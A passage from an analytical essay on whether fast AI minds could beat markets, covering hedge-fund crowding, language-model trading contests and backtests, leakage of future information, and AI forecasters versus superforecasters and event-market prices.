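The same firm ran both funds with the same data and talent, and the many-bets formula explains a good part of the difference between them. A fund that replaces its holdings twice a year makes one twenty-fifth as many bets as one that replaces them fifty times. With the same hit rate and independent bets, its Sharpe ratio is a fifth as high. A faster mind would also have to choose between holding shares longer, which lets a fund invest far more money, and keeping the many separate bets that made Medallion dependable.

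### Rivals that think equally fast

So far the faster mind has traded mostly against humans and their programs. If other firms could buy or build the same thing, it would soon be trading against equally fast minds too.

Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy, which anyone could have found in public price data, suggests how much competition can reduce returns. Its average daily return before trading costs fell by nine tenths, from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in 2007. Over those years, the assets of the two groups of hedge funds most likely to use such methods grew to more than $160 billion. Less volatile share prices and changes to exchange rules also contributed to the decline. As profits shrank, funds borrowed more to keep their returns up, which made the strategy so dangerous in August 2007.

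The square-root rule can be extended to several traders with the same forecast. Suppose they all trade at once, each choosing the order that is best given what the others do, and everyone pays the impact of the combined orders. With k traders, the combined profit is proportional to

(2k)² / (2k + 1)³

The table compares this with the profit of a single trader who has the forecast to himself.

| Traders with the same forecast | Combined profit | Profit of each |
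|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 43% |
| 5 | 51% | 10% |
| 10 | 29% | 3% |

Two equally fast minds could both do well, but ten competing for the same trades would eliminate most of the profit, even though each forecast as well as before. Some would stop trading once their share no longer covered the cost of their research, as Grossman and Stiglitz's model implies, and the rest would earn a little more.

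Medallion's history is the best evidence against this pessimistic calculation. Its returns before fees were as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s, even though rivals had hired many mathematicians by then. Renaissance guarded its methods, sued when two researchers left for a competitor, and kept adding signals as old ones faded. A firm can therefore stay ahead for decades if it knows things its competitors don't. A faster mind that studied unusual data might do the same against equally fast rivals, but its profit would then come from what it chose to study and the data it obtained.

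Equally fast minds that learned from the same records would also tend to find the same patterns and hold the same shares, as the funds of 2007 did. In a letter to investors that August, Simons conceded that other hedge funds undoubtedly shared some of Renaissance's signals. Copies of a single AI system would share far more of them. A forced sale by one copy would then cause losses for all the others, and if they reacted in milliseconds, three days of losses could happen before any human noticed.

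The recovery might be just as quick. Khandani and Lo suggest that Friday's rebound came partly from investors who saw that the shares were too cheap and had cash to buy them. Fast minds would recognise such bargains within moments, but those that already held the same positions with borrowed money would be selling, even if they knew it was a bad time to sell.

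## Language models as traders, 2025–2026

Language models already have part of a faster mind's advantage. They can read a company's annual report in seconds and write an analysis in a minute or two, and a firm can run thousands of copies at once. If fast reading and reasoning were enough to beat the market, their trading records should show it by now. But they are an imperfect stand-in for a faster mind because their judgment is worse than a capable human's in some tasks and better in others, so bad judgment may be to blame when they lose money.

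### Contests with real money

In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each and let them trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days without human help. The contest, Alpha Arena, used contracts that follow a coin's price and allow bets of up to 20 times the trader's money. Every three minutes each model received prices and other market data, but no news, and chose whether to buy, sell or hold.

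Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22% and DeepSeek gained 5%. The other four lost heavily, though accounts differ on how much. 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives a loss of 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the final balance in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* implies 42%. Both rank GPT-5 last, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that it lost 63%. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said the company had made the test hard on purpose, since language models handle long series of numbers badly and were given nothing else. That is a fair excuse for the losses, because the contest left out the written material that these models read best.

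From late November, eight models traded tokens that follow the prices of American technology shares. They played four versions of the contest: a baseline, one with defensive rules, one that let the models see their rivals' results, and one that encouraged high leverage. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models had lost about a third of their money after two weeks. Grok 4.20 had the best result, gaining 35% with 158 trades in the version that showed rivals' results. Qwen, given the same instructions, made 1,418 trades, compared with 43 when it won the first contest.

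Thousands of people have also funded language-model traders. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts on a platform run by the authors' own company. The accounts traded twelve memecoins (coins that exist mainly for speculation) for 21 days in early 2026. Only 16% made a profit, and the median account lost about half its money. But every trade cost 2.3% in fees, enough to halve an account that traded its whole balance 30 times. The average agent made nearly 90 transactions. Most were of unknown size relative to the account, but fees could explain much of the loss.

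The record is better evidence about crowding. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model, and on one day 1,544 of them bought the same coin within an hour. Of the agents that bought on the coin's launch day and still held it when Barton and colleagues checked, 89% were losing money. The copies of one model crowded into the same trade, as the hedge funds Khandani and Lo studied did in 2007, but without first spending years searching the same price history.

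The company's next group of agents traded from June to August 2026, mostly with imaginary money at live prices. It also lost money, despite paying much lower fees. In a four-day comparison, 41% of the agents' completed trades were profitable, against 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The agents typically used five times leverage whether markets were calm or volatile. The share of positions that lost so much that the exchange would have forced them closed rose from 0.7% in the calmest sixth of cases to 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. The language models in the Crystal Ball game had sized their bets just as carelessly.

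### What seventeen days can prove

Short contests reveal very little about skill. Take a trader with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2, about as good as the Medallion fund. By the dependability formula, the chance of being ahead after 17 days is

Φ(2 × √(17/365)) ≈ 67%

so this excellent trader would lose money in one contest out of three. Against five rivals who had no skill and equally volatile results, the trader would win about 27% of the time, compared with 17% for a trader with no skill. Ruling out luck at the customary threshold in 17 days would take a yearly ratio of about 9.

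A blog post, *Zero alpha* (2025), tests the first Alpha Arena contest more directly by simulating random trading in the same coins, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. Around 27 October, when Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, random trading did as well as the leader about 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do as well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Most of the two models' gains disappeared the following week.

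The losses don't prove much either, because the 32 results in the second contest weren't independent. Eight models were trading the same few shares over the same two weeks, so a single bad week could make most of them lose money together. If each result had been an independent coin toss, the chance of six or fewer winners would have been about 1 in 3,700, but that figure makes the losses look more unusual than they were.

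The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Simulated trading at live prices has gone no better. In a contest that began in November 2025, agents traded American shares every hour with an imaginary $10,000 each. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models with excellent financial knowledge struggled to use it in trading.

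### Keeping the future out of a backtest

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested language models in live markets for 50 days. Because the test was live, it cannot be repeated with models released later. A backtest can be repeated with any model over any number of years, but information from the future can leak into it.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) shows how easily news can leak future information into a backtest. Suppose a company reports good results at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the New York market closes, and its shares open 3% higher the next morning. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so they pair the report with that day's 4:00 p.m. price. The simulated trader then buys at 4:00 using news published at 4:05, and the backtest records a 3% gain that nobody could have earned by trading on the report.

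Wang measured the effect with a trading rule that buys a share for one day after a headline about better-than-expected earnings or a raised outlook, and bets against it after the opposite news.

| Wang's headline rule, 2026 | Matched by date, traded from the close | Matched by publication time, traded from the next open |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 444 | 458 |
| Average gain per trade | 32.0 basis points | −6.7 basis points |
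| Average gain on the 178 headlines published after the close | 103.0 basis points | −8.3 basis points |

If each of those 178 headlines led to one trade, those trades earned 178 × 103.0, or about 18,300 basis points. The whole strategy earned only 444 × 32.0, or about 14,200. The other 266 trades therefore lost an average of about 15 basis points each, and the strategy's entire profit came from reading headlines before they were published.

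The other source of leakage is a model's memory of the period, which correct publication times don't remove. It may also have helped the language models in the Crystal Ball game. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the real movements was 0.69, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect ordering. It got the direction right 75% of the time. In the table of hit rates, a perfect reader of the news achieves this when the news explains half of all price movement. For periods after the end of the model's training data, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could easily be chance.

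However, a model may not use an answer it remembers. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna the real company names did not improve its forecasts for 2022 when it also had price data. Other models may make more use of what they remember. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which Step-3.5-Flash, a Chinese model, saw only prices, yet justified buying Kweichow Moutai stock because the company was the "liquor leader". With names and dates hidden and no price data, the model held only cash.

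Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, includes a test for leaks of future information in its own code. The test replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then replays the model's recorded answers. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, there has been a leak. Wang planted 48 leaks of four kinds, and the test caught them all once it used days on which the agent had made a decision. It missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data, including headlines matched by date, when the days were picked at fixed fractions of the period.

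Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies and found none that fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of shares, trading costs or the choice among versions of the strategy. The developers of one system, FinMem, chose its risk setting by checking which one earned the most in the test itself. Another system, FinCon, traded only shares with more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined, a count no trader could have known at the start. Of ten studies with clearly dated tests on real prices, eight tested for less than a year. Xu and colleagues assessed how well the studies were reported, so some of the profits may still be real, but readers cannot tell which ones.

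### Ninety-one runs through three markets

After closing the leaks, Wang let six models trade 56 large American companies through the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, small enough to run on a laptop, to mid-size commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent started with $100,000, made decisions after every fifth trading day, and could hold at most ten companies. Its orders went through at the next morning's price, with realistic costs. In the "blind" runs, Wang replaced company names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescaled prices to start at 100.

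In 2026 no model's blind runs returned more than 8.1% on average, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 12.1%. All six models lost less than that fund in 2022, but only because they kept much of their money in cash. They timed their moves into and out of cash poorly in the 2020 crash, with 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked, 14% at its lowest point, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. An old trend-following rule made 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020. The 2020 figure overstates the rule's merit because Wang's list contains companies that are large today and had therefore mostly done well, but the models chose from the same list.

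Wang split each run's return into factor exposure and alpha, using the market, company size, growth shares and recent winners as factors. In the median run, factor exposure made up 78% of the combined size of the two parts. None of the 91 runs had an alpha distinguishable from zero.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a run covers only about a year. The typical standard error of a run's alpha was 7.2 percentage points, so an agent with a true alpha of 10% would usually have failed the test. An alpha of 4% would be high for a fund manager, but it would take about 13 years to confirm. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so a positive alpha shared by these models is unlikely.

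Individual decisions support the same conclusion with far more data. The runs contained 9,101 purchases and sales, and half of them beat the S&P 500 fund over the next five days. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision about a random company in the same industry. A trader without skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the agents' runs ranked at the 54th. Very good runs were no more common than very bad ones.

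Wang then had two models trade all three periods again without any news. Their returns changed by −0.3 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to 2.7. Giving them headlines about the wrong companies did no measurable harm either. The test could have missed a benefit of two or three percentage points from news, but not a large one. The five models that traded regularly did respond to the news by favoring shares with good news, but good news barely predicted the following week's returns.

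This seems to contradict Didisheim and colleagues, whose news-based portfolio did well even among large companies. But their method spread its money over far more stocks and was trained on past returns to detect how investors tend to misjudge different kinds of news. Wang's agents had ten positions and no such training, and although they could interpret the headlines, the rest of the market could too.

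### Would trading sooner have helped?

Wang's agents often traded many hours after a headline came out, but a fast mind would trade much sooner. Wang therefore checked how prices moved during the first hour, using 2026 headlines about ten heavily covered companies. After headlines about earnings or company forecasts, the share moved 0.40% further than the market in the direction of the news within about an hour. A trader who entered at the end of that hour and held until the next day's close earned another 0.41% after costs, but this figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

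Someone trading within minutes should have caught more of the movement. In the 58 days for which Wang had five-minute prices, trading that quickly earned an average of 0.28% per earnings headline, and waiting up to an hour made no clear difference. But there were only 38 of these headlines, and the standard error was nearly half a percentage point. Detecting a true gain of 0.4% would take about five times as many headlines. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence that slow trading on headlines earned little, but it provides very little evidence about fast trading.

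Infrequent trading doesn't look like the agents' main problem. In Barton and colleagues' second group, positions held for less than an hour had a median loss of 0.15%, while those held for more than a day gained 0.23%. In Zhu and colleagues' Chinese benchmark, the four models with the lowest returns also traded the most, with a yearly turnover of 73 to 101 times their portfolio. The five with the highest returns had a turnover of 14 to 44 times. Selling one share to buy another cost 0.20% in that test, so replacing the whole portfolio a hundred times a year would cost about 20%. The models chose how often to trade in both studies, so frequent trading may not have caused the lower returns, because worse traders may also tend to trade more.

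### More thinking time

In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several of the strongest models of autumn 2026 and varied how much they thought. They also had each model write a program to pick shares, much as researchers at a quantitative fund do, instead of picking the shares itself.

The models had records of individual orders and trades in 3,042 Chinese shares. Each model could test up to five versions of its program on prices from 2022 and 2023 and use the results to improve it. It then had to choose one version, which Qian and colleagues tested on 2024 prices, including trading costs. Nine models did this at every level of reasoning effort they offer, making 38 combinations of model and effort level.

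Investing equally in every share in the market would have returned 17.1% in 2024 before costs. None of the nine models beat that with its highest-scoring program. Of the 38 combinations, only GPT-6 Sol at medium effort did, returning 18.4%, but its portfolio lost more than a third of its value at one point in the year. One narrow win in 38 attempts is not evidence of skill.

| Model | 2024 return, lowest effort | 2024 return, highest effort | Best return at any effort |
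|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.4% | 8.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.4% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −29.4% | −4.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −6.2% | −19.1% | −2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −9.5% | −12.2% | −0.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | −8.6% | −7.8% | −7.8% |
| Kimi K3 | −8.5% | −25.6% | −8.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −24.1% | −11.0% | −5.7% |

Six of the nine models earned more at their highest effort than at their lowest, and the average improvement was about 3 percentage points. Individual changes ranged from a 25-point gain to a 17-point loss, so the average could easily be chance. All three OpenAI models improved by between 6 and 9 points, which is some evidence that a faster mind might trade better.

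GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, shows how the extra thought helped. Its first three programs lost money in both research years. It then added a rule to hold cash unless the typical share had risen over both the past five days and the past twenty. The rule kept the program out of the market until 28 February 2024, while shares fell nearly 30%, but also out of most of the recovery. The program returned 10.7% for the year. A human could have written the rule in one line, but the model worked out that it needed one only after its own programs had failed, and at lower effort it never worked this out.

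The models had some skill at ranking shares, but their portfolios rarely benefited from it. For six of the nine models, the best-performing shares were in the second or third tenth of the ranking, while the program bought the top 75. Feedback also helped less than it seemed to. Revised programs scored about 10 points higher than the models' single-attempt programs on the research years, but under 6 points higher on 2024. Some of what the models learned applied only to the research years, and thinking longer about those two years would not have given them data from another.

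Barton and colleagues found that adding 770,000 tokens of context, the equivalent of several long books, did not measurably improve their agents' choice of trades. They also replayed 416 real trading situations with three leading models and measured how far each model's choices fell short of the best available trade. The shortfalls were almost identical, at 263 to 264 basis points, even though Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheapest of the three. In a related test that forced the models to trade, their picks were about as good as random ones. These were short-term trades in volatile contracts, where even a far more intelligent trader may have had little to find.

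### The models that beat the Chinese index

Some language models have beaten an index in a careful test. Zhu and colleagues had ten models trade the members of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 2026. They hid company names and dates. To test the masking, they asked ten models to identify companies from the masked data, and even the best model included the right company in its five guesses only about 10% of the time. The trading models could look up prices and statistics but had no news or company accounts.

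Five of the ten models beat the index, which returned 36.9%. Zhu and colleagues then divided each model's return into the parts that came from the overall market, from common styles such as buying recent winners or volatile shares, and from choosing particular shares.

| Model | Total return, median run | From the market | From styles | From choosing shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8% | 29.2% | −0.7% |
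| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0% | 11.8% | −14.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 42.5% | 15.5% | −4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0% | 16.6% | 0.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 29.6% | 26.4% | −7.4% |

The last three columns are averages over several runs, so they don't add up to the median return. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the ten models that didn't lose money through its choice of shares, and it gained almost nothing from it. Kimi K2.6 lost the most, at 78 percentage points.

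All ten models gained from their investment styles, including those that did worst overall. These gains alone don't show skill in choosing a style, which would require knowing when to switch. The models' portfolios all leaned toward volatile shares that had recently risen, which was profitable in this period but might lose heavily in another. Conventional machine-learning programs, which were trained on older prices and cannot read text, were also competitive. The best of 18 returned 86.6% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.0, against 1.1 for Qwen. Each took at most a few hours to train on a single chip.

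### The case for the models

The best results for language models come from companies that build or sell such systems. In July 2026, strategists at JPMorgan tested eight agents that shift money between investments as market conditions change. In simulations on past data, all eight beat both a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds and the bank's own rule-based method, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026). This is weaker evidence than eight independent successes would be, because the agents all traded the same history. The language models may also have learned from their training data when markets turned. The strategists warned against treating the simulations as proof and wrote that they were "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent".

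Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund that relies on language models, tests ten of them on the narrower task of predicting the direction of earnings estimates. The models read company filings, analysts' forecasts and transcripts, and can search the web. ChatGPT was right 68% of the time for the last quarter of 2025. The firm's head, Doug Clinton, says results tend to improve with each new model. But the score covers only earnings, and share prices often move for other reasons, as the traders with stolen press releases discovered. An audited record of the fund's alpha over several years would be much better evidence of trading skill than any benchmark score.

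Defenders of the models also reasonably object to the negative results because no hedge fund would use the models as Wang did. Wang tested small and mid-size models, asked each of them once per decision, and gave them no tools and only public information. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents to do better inside a top fund, with its private research and better trading systems. Azhang, quoted by ThinkAdvisor, agrees that the models need a lot of help and "can't really make money by themselves". His company's next contest will let them search the web and think for longer, but it had not begun by late November 2026.

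The objection applies less to Quant-Arena, where strong models wrote and tested their own programs, and to Zhu and colleagues' agents, which could make unlimited tool calls. But both tests used market data that any well-funded rival could study. Wang's experiments with rules suggest what private information might add. GPT-5.6 Luna was told to keep 30% of its money in cash whenever the market looked uncertain. It cut its share holdings in all six comparisons, by about 30 percentage points on average. An agent that follows instructions this closely could probably carry out a profitable strategy it was given. The profit would then belong mostly to whoever had found the strategy or owned the data behind it.

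Public tests may also miss successful models. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge, but that when such strategies do begin to work, "you will not hear about it for a while". Medallion traded for three decades before outsiders saw its yearly results, and a firm whose language model had learned to beat the market would have the same reasons for secrecy.

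## AI forecasters in event markets

Trading shares tests a language model's forecasts of events and prices together. An event market tests only its forecast of an event, such as an election, a ceasefire or next month's inflation figure, so it is a cleaner test of whether an AI can forecast better than a crowd of people with money at stake.

### Reading a price and scoring a forecast

Most event contracts pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 30 cents, someone who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying, while someone who puts it at 20% expects to gain by betting against it. Their orders move the price until the two sides balance, so people read 30 cents as a 30% chance. Event prices respond quickly to news. In an example from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a contract on whether the AI model Grok 4 would come out by the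 end of 2025 jumped to between 95 and 99 cents when Elon Musk announced that it would be released just after 4 July.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

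Suppose the chance of the event, on the best possible reading of the evidence, is r. The average score is then

(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

If r is 70%, a forecast of 80% scores 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22 on average, and a forecast of 70% scores 0.21. The 0.01 comes from the forecaster's mistake, which more thought can reduce. The 0.21 is the irreducible error, which remains even when the forecast equals r.

### A tie with the best human forecasters

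The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which AI systems and people answer the same kinds of questions. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices and interest rates, and half from event markets and forecasting sites. The human standard is the performance of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for news, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to combine their reasoning. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the measured one would still appear about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google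 DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgment because they often concern one-off events.

Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none, and the institute says its results fit a tie better than an AI victory. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised further objections in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, so the institute has to compare AI systems that answered newer questions with people who answered older ones. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although teams that discuss and update their forecasts do better. Both objections seem fair, although the company has a commercial interest in making them. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts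 in autumn 2026.

Metaculus, the forecasting site whose users had put the chance of an invasion of Ukraine at 89%, avoids the problem of old forecasts by having its best human forecasters make new ones in each tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten of these professionals with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability they gave the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave it, so a score of zero is a tie.

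| Tournament | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A gambler who used Kelly's rule to size his bets, relying on the bots' forecasts and betting at odds set by the professionals, would have lost about 18% of his money per question. By summer 2026, the loss would have been about 0.25% per question, which is indistinguishable from zero.

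Individual professionals still took the top four places that summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Running many mediocre forecasters is a poor substitute for running a few good ones, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Longer reasoning may help more. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and a version that reasoned longer, and the longer-reasoning version scored higher in all eight pairs. If extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, that would happen once in 256 tries. The pairs answered the same questions, though, so they weren't fully independent. This result is more encouraging for a faster mind than the mixed results in the share-picking tests.

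### Beating the price

A trader makes nothing by matching a superforecaster if the market price already reflects the same forecast. ForecastBench gives each participant the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. A system that copied this price would look like an excellent forecaster but be useless for trading, and Good Judgment suspects that some systems do little more than that. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

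Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this with 423,396 forecasts on market questions settled by 11 August 2026, comparing each participant's Brier scores with those of the market prices. Of 527 participants with enough settled questions, 442 did clearly worse than the price. Because some of 527 forecasters will look skilled by luck, Dominus corrected for the number of tests, and after that correction none did clearly better than the price.

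The comparison used the price on the day the forecast was due, which was more accurate than the older price that participants saw. This makes it an unfair test of what participants added to the information they were given, but the right test for a trader, who has to buy at the current price.

The leaderboard's Brier Index shows how much the given price matters. A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, and one that always answers 50% scores 50.

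| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| The price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models would have done better by copying the market price they were shown. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market convincingly. Each would pass the usual test for ruling out luck if tested alone, and Dominus thinks testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is good for the superforecasters, because the institute recruited them before anyone knew the answers, although only 57 of their market questions had been settled. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was already near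 the top of the same leaderboard.

The Financial Times ran a similar test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, the AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices for its forecasts. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain that the Fed would cut rates, which it did. The market had put the probability in the low 90s, and the AI had at one point put it below 90%. Good Judgment chose this example from its own successes, and a trader who bet on the cut with the same certainty would have earned only 8 or 9 cents on each dollar staked.

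### How a less accurate forecaster can make money

Alur and colleagues describe the AIA Forecaster, which the hedge fund Bridgewater built. Several copies of a language model research a question separately, and a supervising model checks the points where they disagree. A formula then moves the combined forecast further from 50%, because language models tend to give forecasts that are too close to it.

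On ForecastBench questions, the system was about as accurate as the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues then tested it on 322 contracts about politics, economics and technology that settled in April and May 2025, asking it to forecast each one on five dates. The market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.1106 compared with the system's 0.1258, but combining the two forecasts was more accurate than using the market's alone.

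This can happen when a forecast differs from the market price in the right direction but by too much. Suppose a set of contracts costs 50 cents each, the system forecasts 80%, and 60% of the events happen. The market's Brier score is 0.25 and the system's is 0.28. The average of the two forecasts, 65%, scores 0.2425, which is better than either. A trader who bought every contract would gain an average of 10 cents on each, even though the system's score was worse than the market's.

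The same logic holds in general. Let q be the price, and suppose a trader buys p − q contracts, or bets against the event when that number is negative. The profit is (p − q)(o − q), and some algebra turns its average into

½ [market's Brier score − system's Brier score + average of (p − q)²]

A system can therefore be less accurate than the market and still be profitable if it disagrees with the market enough. In Bridgewater's figures, the system trails the market by 0.0152, so its bets make money if it typically disagrees with the market by more than √0.0152, or about 12 percentage points.

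The success of the combination answers the question without that number. If a combined forecast gives the system a weight w and the market the rest, its Brier score is

market's score − 2w × (average profit) + w² × (average of (p − q)²)

The last term can only make the score worse, so the combination can beat the market only if the average profit is positive. Bridgewater's result implies that trading on its system's disagreements with the market would have made money before costs.

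Alur and colleagues acknowledge that costs might have cancelled out the gain. Some of the markets were also tiny, since the researchers required only 5,000 contracts to have changed hands, which at $1 each means a total payout of no more than $5,000. The researchers ran a backtest, and they estimate that about 1.65% of the system's search results contained information from after the forecast date. Even a few such leaks could make the system's disagreements look better than they were.

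There is some evidence that the system did more than copy market prices. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, it scored 0.085 without seeing prices, compared with 0.096 for the market. With the prices, it scored 0.075. The sample is small and the questions were easier than those in the larger test, but the system had evidently found information in the news that the prices did not reflect.

### From $35 to $2 million

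Two companies that sell AI forecasts claim large profits. In Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the founder of Preseen says his system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American event market. FutureSearch reports beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, and beating Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

Preseen's money would have grown about 57,000-fold, doubling roughly every two weeks. At fair odds, no betting system has more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that, so a single lucky run is an unlikely explanation. But if 57,000 people each bet $35 at fair odds until they lost it or reached $2 million, about one would succeed, and we would be more likely to hear about that person than about the others.

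Preseen's other results make skill more plausible. One of its bots came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, behind two humans, and one beat every human in a Metaculus tournament about finance. But Preseen-Chestnut, one of the company's bots that did well in the spring Cup, had dropped to about 40th place partway through the summer Cup. Chance has a large effect on results over fifty questions.

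The FutureSearch figure is harder to judge. Alexander does not say what period it covers, how much the portfolio fluctuated or how much money it held. A gambler at fair odds can get an 80% chance of a 25% gain by accepting a 20% chance of losing everything. Alexander believes both founders, though he concedes that the stock-market result could be luck. His only evidence for the profits is the founders' word, and a record of trades from the exchange or broker would be better evidence than any tournament result.

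If the Preseen story is true, speed was probably a large part of it. Alexander explains that a skilled human might spend several hours finding a mispriced contract and several more working out what it is worth, then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

If Preseen's system covered 300 markets a week for 30 weeks, its profit averaged about $220 on each of 9,000 markets. A person who needed eight hours per market would earn less than $30 an hour, and covering all 300 each week would take a staff of 60. Few people able to do this work would accept that pay, which may be why the mispricings remained. The $35 also leaves out the cost of the research. FutureSearch charged $8 in credits for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources, and 9,000 forecasts at that price would cost $72,000.

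de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also regards speed as the main advantage of AI forecasters. He is an experienced forecaster who works with Preseen, so he has both inside knowledge and an interest in the company's success. He estimates that a language model does in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He used to think that AI's poorer judgment would hold it back, but now thinks that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long.

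Speed lets one forecaster place many separate small bets, as Medallion does, and none of this requires reacting quickly to news. The strategy has the same limit on capacity as Medallion's. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, the founder said no, because his system had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and other people with similar systems were competing for the rest. A system that reads only public sources can also lose to traders with inside information, like those suspected of betting on military strikes.

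### How much is left to predict

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections. In a passage that Alexander quotes, they argue that world events have a high irreducible error and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". This would mean that the first term in the formula for the average Brier score is already close to zero for the best humans.

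Daniel Reeves supports this view with a 2010 study he co-wrote, which found that prediction markets' errors on American football results and film revenues were only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. If thousands of people betting money barely improve on a simple formula, even a better mind may have little room to make more accurate forecasts.

Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that football is a misleading example because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In that study the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. The professionals on Metaculus, who mostly answer questions about world affairs, beat 0.25 by about 0.13, which leaves them with an average score of about 0.12. The argument depends on how much of that 0.12 is irreducible, which nobody knows.

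Alexander guesses at the answer by analogy with earlier advances, such as the lead chess programs now have over human champions. He estimates that if a market priced an event at 50% and the event then happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it a probability between 54% and 62%. He admits that 54% might sound disappointing but says he would be very excited by it. He stresses that the estimate is rough, and puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%.

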